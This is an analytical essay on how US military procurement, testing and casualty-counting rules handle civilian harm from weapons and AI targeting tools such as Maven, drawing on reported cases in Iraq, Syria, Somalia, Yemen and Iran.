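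Missiles and other munitions must pass a separate lethality test, in which testers fire them at "appropriate targets configured for combat". The law doesn't require testers to record what the explosion would do to people near the target, so the test might not show the difference between missiles A and B. Testers could measure the difference by placing instrumented dummies around the target, as they already do inside vehicles.

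The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, tells programmes how to write the plans for these tests. Its *Force Protection and Personnel Casualties*, an undated document from 2010 or later, calls for measures such as "expected casualties" among a system's occupants, with details of the type and severity of their injuries. By contrast, the 2015 method for estimating civilian casualties counts a broken arm and a death as one casualty each. The DOT&E guidance also warns that crews often face threats beyond those in the requirements, which encourages testers to look for dangers that the buyers left out.

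| Rule | Own forces | Enemy | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force protection parameter (until the 2025 reform) | Protection from hostile action | Not measured | Friendly civilians only |
| Survivability test | Potential casualties among users | Not measured | Not measured |
| Lethality test | Not measured | Effect on the target | Not measured |
| DOT&E guidance | Expected casualties, by type and severity of injury | Not measured | Not measured |

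The Pentagon's test office has to approve the test plans, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half. The law lets the Secretary waive the tests if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and lets the President suspend them in wartime.

These rules fit AI software badly. A program that ranks targets has no crew and no armour, so it is not a covered system unless the Secretary designates it as one. Without that designation, nobody has to test whether its advice would get soldiers killed either. If its advice sends a platoon down a mined road, the platoon's commanders will learn of the deaths and can stop using the program, but civilians on the other side of a war have no such influence on the buyer.

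### What US policy says about civilians

Before the Pentagon buys a new weapon, its lawyers must review whether the weapon is consistent with the law of war. This gives civilians some protection, because the lawyers would reject a weapon that nobody could aim at a military target. The review sets a minimum standard, which missiles A and B would both meet because commanders can use either one lawfully.

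The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires human judgment over the use of force, realistic testing, and designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Those failures include "unintended engagements", a term that covers collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intentions allow. Civilian deaths can therefore count as a fault in the design. The directive sets no maximum rate for such failures, so each programme and the officials who review it must decide what rate is acceptable.

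US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use. One exception covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects such as incoming missiles, not people. The exception makes sense because a crew can't wait for a person to approve each shot, but it means the weapons with the lightest review are ones that protect the user's own forces. Software that only recommends targets to a person falls largely outside the directive, which applies to weapon systems.

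The 2022 civilian-harm plan and Instruction 3000.17, which made it standing policy in December 2023, dealt mainly with operations. They gave commands and their advisers duties such as mapping where civilians were before an attack. A supplier could meet every term of its contract with software that made those duties harder to perform.

People who wanted the programme to succeed also criticised it. ProPublica reported that the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, found that the military was still slow to compensate victims and that outsiders had trouble monitoring some of the new policies.

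### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The policy depends on staff to carry it out. At its height the programme had about 200 people across the military, but former staff told ProPublica that around 90% of it had gone by March 2026. Most commands had one adviser left or none. Central Command refilled "a handful" of posts to help with the war in Iran.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which coordinated the work, shrank from 40 civilians, troops and contractors in January 2025 to seven civilians and two service members by the end of the year. The Pentagon reported these figures in its annual report, dated April 2026, which Turse obtained before its release. Officials cannot formally close the centre without Congress's approval, but this requirement did not protect its staff or budget. Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm and lost his post in the cuts, said it now exists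 mostly on paper.

The Pentagon also stopped building a database that would have brought records of civilian harm together. Such records could help buyers set a threshold for a new tool's performance. Without them, officials who wanted to require the tool to halve the rate of wrong strikes would first have to find out the current rate.

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general described much of the civilian-protection work as "inactive", according to Turse. Democratic lawmakers, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, argued that the cuts had left the department unable to carry out duties Congress had imposed on it.

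Some work continued inside Maven, the targeting software, for which the centre helped to develop a tool that gives commands more information about the civilians in an area. A defence official told Turse that the tool added a "better layer of protection". A requirement for the tool could set a maximum age for its data, or the share of known schools and clinics that it must display.

Staff might have done this checking in Minab. Former personnel told ProPublica that under the old framework, advisers would have begun work months before the war and updated the no-strike list. Maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. No one can know whether the advisers would have caught the error, because earlier staff had missed it too.

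### The Pentagon's reasons

The memo on requirements says the reform is needed to deter enemies, which depends on fielding new technology faster. It sets one test for every part of the department: whether it is "accelerating the delivery of integrated capabilities" that solve the most pressing operational problems. A slow purchase can lead to deaths, including civilian ones, if a safer weapon arrives after the war. But under the memo's test, a programme passes if it delivers one missile a year earlier than another, and may fail if it delays to reduce the danger to bystanders.

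Critics of the civilian-harm programme told ProPublica that the law of war and the targeting rules already protect civilians, and that more oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. But some duplication is useful, because two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors together catch 96%. Commanders also seem to have valued the programme. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote during his confirmation that they "see positive impacts" from it. One former adviser put its budget at $7 million, about the price of three Tomahawk missiles.

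A much older argument holds that a fiercer war is a kinder one because it ends sooner. The Lieber Code, the rules that the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, stated it plainly: "The more vigorously wars are pursued, the better it is for humanity." If a fast campaign kills r₁ civilians a day for T₁ days, and a slow one kills r₂ a day for T₂ days, the fast one kills fewer in total when

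$$r_1 T_1 < r_2 T_2$$

So doubling the daily toll saves lives only if it cuts the length of the war by more than half.

The war with Iran provides figures for this formula. Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and that Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, or about 42 a day. A slower campaign that killed a quarter as many each day would have reached the same total after 160 days, so the argument depends on whether a slower war would have lasted longer than that. We can't observe how long it would have lasted. The ceasefire that followed the first 40 days collapsed in July, so the actual war did not end then either.

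The argument also assumes that civilian deaths don't prolong a war. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, believed that they do. He argued that every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies, which he called "insurgent math". If he was right, and one in a hundred of those enemies kills an American soldier, each civilian death leads, on average, to at least a tenth of a soldier's death. Even an army that cared only about its own soldiers should then give w_c at least a tenth of the value of w_o. McChrystal's ten is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but any number above zero gives a buyer focused on lethality a reason to limit civilian harm.

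### Contracts for "any lawful use"

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. In it, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful military uses. He also said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

Most developers of language models publish usage policies that rule out certain applications. Under a contract that includes such a policy, a use must be both lawful and permitted by the policy. The new contract language requires only that the use be lawful.

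Anthropic objected because it wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. In late February Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages defence contractors from using its products, and Anthropic went to court.

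The Pentagon has a serious argument for its lawful-use clause. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a supplier that cut off a tool during an operation could get soldiers killed. The clause's weakness is that the buyer also interprets the law. If officials interpret "direct participation in hostilities" broadly enough to include refinery workers, using a tool to list those workers as targets is lawful by the buyer's standard, and the supplier has no contractual ground to object.

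Shoker and Dorsey think the dispute concerned the wrong systems. They call the companies' red lines "a remarkably low bar", because a ban on weapons that act without people leaves out the software that already helps people choose targets. Such a ban would not have prevented the use of Claude with Maven in Iran. Neither the clause nor the red lines would give a buyer the number of civilians a tool mistakes for fighters, or score one lawful plan higher than another because it kills fewer people.

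A test could supply that number, but the developers' own tests mostly don't. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the checks that companies run before selling a model to consumers or governments do not cover the law of war or military decision support. Laws on dangerous AI have tended to leave those uses out too. Shoker and Dorsey argue that a state should have to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, instead of waiting for evidence of harm. They also argue that when technology makes new precautions feasible, the legal duty to take them may grow. If Maven can easily show recent images of every proposed target, an army will find it harder to justify not looking at them.

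The Pentagon has a chance to write such a requirement for Maven. In March 2026 Reuters reported a memo from Feinberg directing that Maven become a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. That status gives a system a lasting place in the budget and usually formal requirements. If those requirements cover only the time from detection to strike, Maven will improve mainly in speed.

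### Britain, the Netherlands and NATO

Britain and the Netherlands have joined Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires them to determine whether the law would forbid using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. As in the United States, this review can stop an unlawful weapon but doesn't favour the less harmful of two lawful ones.

A British Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, JSP 936, requires teams to assess an AI system's good and bad effects on people throughout the system's life. It also requires someone to take responsibility for the risks. This gives a project team a reason to consider bystanders before it writes a contract. But the directive sets no common threshold for acceptable harm, so a team could accurately describe the danger to civilians and still choose a more dangerous missile because it is cheaper.

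The Dutch government wants weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", and its own experience shows that control also depends on information. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives inside detonated and destroyed much of the surrounding district, killing at least 70 civilians. The American method for estimating casualties leaves out such secondary explosions. In January 2025 an independent commission concluded that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on its coalition partners' information and could not properly judge the risk itself.

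An army that buys another country's software can also adopt that country's categories for who counts as a civilian and which deaths to predict. NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir in 2025. If that version uses American categories, European officers will apply them unless their governments ask for changes in the contract. A buyer could at least demand to see the categories and run its own tests.

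### Proposals at the United Nations

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. Many favour banning weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulating the rest. In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and use where civilians are present.

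Such limits would be easier to test than a general duty to spare civilians. Suppose a weapon searches four square kilometres, each with 500 residents, and its software mistakes one person in 10,000 for a target. It passes over 2,000 people per flight, so it makes 200 wrongful attacks in a thousand flights on average. Restricting the search to one square kilometre would cut that to 50 with the same software. A buyer can write the area limit into a contract and check on a test range that the weapon stays within it, without knowing where the next war will be.

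A ban on targeting people would also remove the hardest judgments about whether someone is surrendering or injured. It would protect enemy combatants as well as civilians, at least from weapons that choose their own targets. It would not protect people inside a civilian vehicle that the weapon misidentifies as military. Armies facing large infantry forces may reject the ban, because a weapon that can attack only equipment is of little use against soldiers on foot.

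Most of these proposals cover only weapons that attack without further human action, which leaves out software like Maven. A buyer of such software would have to use the contract to limit the area searched, the rate of false identifications and the age of the data.

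## What is counted after a strike

A contract can limit how often software mistakes civilians for fighters, but in wartime the buyer can enforce that limit only if someone records the mistakes. Developers need the same records to improve the software, and analysts need them to correct the casualty estimates they make before a strike.

Suppose a target-finding tool's errors kill 50 civilians, whom it wrongly marked as fighters, and 10 soldiers, who died at the hands of fighters it failed to mark. If the army records every soldier's death but only one civilian death in ten, its files show 10 dead soldiers and 5 dead civilians. The developers would conclude that the tool misses too many threats and lower its threshold for marking people, so the next version would kill more civilians. If s_o and s_c are the shares of own-force and civilian deaths that the army records, then judging a tool by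 recorded deaths means using the ratio

$$\frac{s_o\,w_o}{s_c\,w_c}$$

In this example, an army that meant to count soldiers and civilians equally would be giving a soldier ten times the weight.

Casualty estimates can drift in the same way. Suppose analysts predict 100 civilian casualties over a year, the strikes cause 300, and investigators confirm 60. Analysts who adjusted their estimates to match the confirmed count would cut them by 40%, when they should triple them.

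### From a report to an official death

The United States military is one of the few that publish a count of the civilians they have killed. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) describes how it reaches that count in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*.

The process starts with a report of harm from ground units, aircrews, journalists, social media, relatives or aid groups. A team called a civilian harm assessment cell needs a date, a time, a specific location and some indication that US forces were responsible. It then looks for a US operation that matches. If it finds none, it can recommend closing the case. Otherwise, people who had no direct part in the strike review the video, intelligence and any interviews. A commander then approves their findings, sends them back or orders a fuller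 investigation. Commanders can reopen a case if new evidence emerges.

The military accepts a report if US forces "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. This 50% threshold gives no more weight to wrongly rejecting a report than to wrongly accepting one. The rule is reasonable for a single case but can distort a total. If ten reports each have a 40% chance of being true, the military rejects all ten, although about four are probably true. Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of four, which is a better figure to use when judging a tool from these records.

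The count covers only deaths caused by US-operated weapons, so it excludes people killed when an ally bombs a target that American software found. It also excludes civilians who, in the military's judgment, gave up their protection by taking part in hostilities.

### How the military counts its own dead

An army knows the name of every soldier it deploys, so it can notice a death without waiting for an outsider to report it. The Pentagon publishes its own losses in a central online system that covers deaths and injuries, including those from accidents and illness. *Pentagon moving to modify its online portal for reporting U.S. military casualties* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to add a "Pending Adjudication" category, which would let the Pentagon list new casualties immediately and decide later whether each was due to hostile action. The military does not list civilian casualties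 provisionally in this way. When it compiled its figures for 2025, it was still assessing 15 incidents in Yemen and included nobody from them in the total.

Records of soldiers' deaths have faults too. In September 2026 the Washington Post reported that more US troops had died during the war with Iran than the Pentagon had disclosed. The Pentagon said an internal audit had prompted its planned changes to its record systems. Virginia Burger, a former Marine officer at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the existing systems were adequate if officials used them properly. But soldiers' families, comrades and representatives in Congress can notice a missing name and demand an explanation.

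Correcting the civilian record can take years. In April 2018 a US air strike near El Burr, in Somalia, killed a woman, a child and a teenage boy. The military had acknowledged the deaths of the woman and child before 2025, but it accepted that the strike had killed the boy only that year, after outside groups supplied more information and analysts re-examined the footage. Developers would have replaced any software involved long before then.

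### The size of the gap

In December 2021 the New York Times published a review of 1,311 US assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the reports. Its investigators had visited the strike site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. The military attributed 4% of the incidents to mistaken identity. The reporter, Azmat Khan, found that it was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the sites she visited, and that these incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The military's records therefore understated mistaken identity, the kind of error that target-finding software is most likely to make or prevent.

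Khan and Anand Gopal had used a different method for the same newspaper in 2017. They visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq instead of starting from complaints. They found that one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, while the official data implied one in 157. Their sample covered only part of Iraq, but it included strikes that nobody had reported to the military.

Airwars compiles local reports of civilian harm. Its *US Forces in Somalia*, archived in 2025, puts civilian deaths at 91 to 167, while US forces had confirmed five. The range covers incidents that US forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources report. It leaves out many weaker allegations, which would bring the total to between 244 and 407. Even if only 91 civilians died, the official count includes about one death in 18. An army that used that count to compare weapons or software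 would give a civilian death about 5% of its nominal weight.

The Pentagon accepted that its operations in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243, all in three air strikes in Yemen. The strikes hit the capital, Sanaa, on 6 April, the port of Ras Isa on 17 April and a detention centre in Saada on 28 April. The death toll is uncertain because the Pentagon's report is inconsistent about Saada. Its table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, while the text reverses the two numbers. The total of 153 deaths uses the table's figure, and would be 132 if the text is right.

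Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports at least 224 civilian deaths in 30 or more incidents during that seven-week campaign. The military has accepted about two-thirds as many deaths, but only a tenth as many incidents. For the strikes it accepted, the two counts are close. The military counted five deaths in Sanaa and 80 at the port, while Airwars had found three or four in Sanaa and at least 84 at the port. Most of the gap therefore comes from smaller incidents missing from the official record, though the 15 open cases may narrow it. A tool that often caused one or two wrongful deaths could look safe in such a record.

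Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the military. The port strike was also widely reported, but the official count depends in part on outsiders with the time and skill to file a usable report.

The Department of War attributes such gaps to differences in information and method. It has operational data and intelligence that outside groups lack, and it warns that media reports and interviews alone can be incomplete or wrong. Airwars could mistake a fighter for a civilian or blame the United States for someone else's strike. But the military's reviewers also lacked important evidence. The area was contested, so they did not visit any of the three Yemeni sites or interview witnesses.

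*US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm. By 3 December 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year. *Somali Civilian Deaths Intensify Scrutiny of US Operations* (2026) summarises a Guardian investigation, which found that a US drone strike on the town of Jamaame in November 2025 killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. The US military acknowledged strikes in the area but no civilian casualties.

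### The people killed on boats

In September 2025, US forces began attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the eastern Pacific. By the end of the year they had killed more than 100 people. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's count of civilian deaths for the year includes none of them.

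US Southern Command, which is responsible for the region, assessed that none of its operations in 2025 had caused civilian casualties. The Pentagon's report gives no explicit reason, but it describes the targets as "narco-terrorists" and refers readers to the Law of War Manual for the difference between civilians and combatants. The administration maintains that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people on the boats were unlawful combatants. If so, their deaths do not count as civilian casualties. Many legal scholars disagree, because transporting drugs is a crime, not an attack. On their view, the dead were civilians, and the total for 2025 would be above 250.

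Outsiders also struggle to contest Southern Command's count. When Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties, the command replied that it did not have the infrastructure to deal with such reports, according to Zhang.

A label that makes someone a target can also keep their death from being recorded as a mistake, as with the Obama administration's counts of military-age men. If software mistakes a fishing boat for a smuggler's and reviewers of the strike don't check that label, they will record no civilian deaths and no error. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that looser targeting standards in Somalia could similarly lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

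### Project Maven in Somalia and Syria

US forces began using Maven's image-recognition software in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and the Intercept, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The table's counts come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

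| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19.

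Maven may have caused some of the extra strikes, since its purposes include finding more targets and speeding up attacks. But other developments could also have caused them. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. In October 2017 a truck bomb widely blamed on al-Shabaab killed more than 500 people in Mogadishu, giving the United States a further reason to attack the group.

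The looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the higher toll per strike. They took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes months under both the old and new rules. If that period were split at March 2017, the rules would be the better explanation if harm per strike rose in the spring and stayed level after December, while a rise only after December would strengthen the case against Maven.

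The difference could also be due to chance. The last row of the table implies that about 9 of the 64 strikes before Maven were harmful, and at least 31 of the 153 after. Even if the risk had not changed, a difference of that size would arise about one time in four.

The figures support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but they don't show that it increased harm. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it. The early models' test results are also inconclusive. Manson reports that the first generation detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, but Maven's developers had trained it on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, so it may have done better there.

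One case from Syria shows how a tool's mistakes can be left out of its record. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven was right that there was a vehicle on the road, and because the claim was rejected, official records would show a correct detection and no harm to civilians.

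The other case is a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. US forces hit more than 85 targets that night, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian. When reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) adds that none of the hundreds of US assessments the group has examined covered the technology used to choose the target.

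### Evidence that AI can protect civilians

The most direct evidence in AI's favour is the exercise in which a prototype AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence built the assistant and tested it with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), three other corps then asked for access, which suggests that officers found it useful. But nobody has reported whether commanders who used it chose less harmful attacks.

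The causes of past harm are also a good argument for such tools. If mistaken identity accounts for a third of civilian casualties, as at the sites Khan visited, a tool that prevented half of those mistakes would reduce casualties by a sixth. At Barisha the software detected something that people had overlooked, and it could also alert a crew to a family approaching a target. However, if the tool also led commanders to carry out 20% more strikes, the extra casualties would cancel the reduction.

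Palantir told Airwars and the Intercept that the technology it supplies is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its statement included no casualty figures. The published evidence makes it plausible that AI could reduce civilian harm, but does not show that it has done so in a war.

### A cancelled database and an AI assistant

The Pentagon stopped building a database that would have made questions about civilian harm easier to answer. Central Command had once told Airwars that its figures on accepted civilian harm were "not immediately on hand" because they were spread across several operations. A 2021 inspector general's evaluation had found that incomplete casualty files left the command unable to draw and apply appropriate lessons.

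The new platform would have given commands a standard way to report and store incidents. Developers had completed three of its five trial releases, and it was on course for first use on 1 October 2025, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026). The Army then stopped funding it, and the inspector general notes that the civilian protection centre now lacks the platform's tools for three of the nine purposes that Congress had set. The centre has begun looking for a temporary substitute among the department's existing systems.

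The Pentagon disputes that it needs a plan to comply with the law. The under secretary for policy told the inspector general that the department had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. He said policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities and that reviews of the centre and the policy were under way. The inspector general replied that the law requires the department to carry out specific tasks as well as fill posts, and listed the recommendation as unresolved.

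In July 2026, Turse reported that the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. According to the Department of War, the assistant is the prototype from the exercise and is meant to help staff analyse information about civilians during operations. The department doesn't describe it as reviewing casualties after a strike or deciding whether reports of civilian deaths are true.

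AI could still be used in those reviews later. A study for the centre suggested that a large war may require broader estimates of civilian harm, because thousands of strikes might leave no time to examine each one. It recommended using AI to analyse the data. Software could match reports to strike logs or search old footage for people whom reviewers had missed. But an estimate for a whole region cannot show which tool contributed to which death.

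Past decisions would also make poor training data. The military rejected about 84% of the reports in the files the Times reviewed, so a program that rejected every report would have matched the reviewers' decisions about 84% of the time. If developers judged the program by how often it matched those decisions, they would be training it to repeat the undercount.

### What data would show

To find out whether a tool's errors fall mainly on civilians, investigators would first need to know which strikes it influenced. A log for each strike could record the software's version, its recommendation and confidence level, what the officer changed, and how many casualties planners expected. Part of this record may already exist, since Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI. The military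 could copy that notice into the strike file.

To compare the number of civilians killed because of false alarms with the number of soldiers killed because of missed threats, investigators would need to review both strikes and attacks on the army's own soldiers. They would need to examine a random sample of strikes, including ones that drew no complaint, and establish who died and whether each person was a lawful target, without relying on the label that led to the strike. For the attacks on soldiers, they would need to check whether the software had failed to flag the attackers.

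Investigators would need about 600 strikes with the software and 600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between civilian harm in 14% of strikes and in 20%, roughly the Somali rates. Airwars' comparison covered 217 strikes in total. The war with Iran produced more than enough strikes, but if Maven was used in nearly all of them, there may be too few without it for a comparison.

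Developers could avoid this problem by running the software on archived footage of past operations without giving it the outcomes. They would count the civilians it marked as threats and the attackers it missed, then compare the results with what human analysts decided at the time. The archive would need to include both the strikes that the military wrongly cleared and the ambushes that killed its soldiers. For the strikes, someone would have to visit the sites and talk to the survivors.
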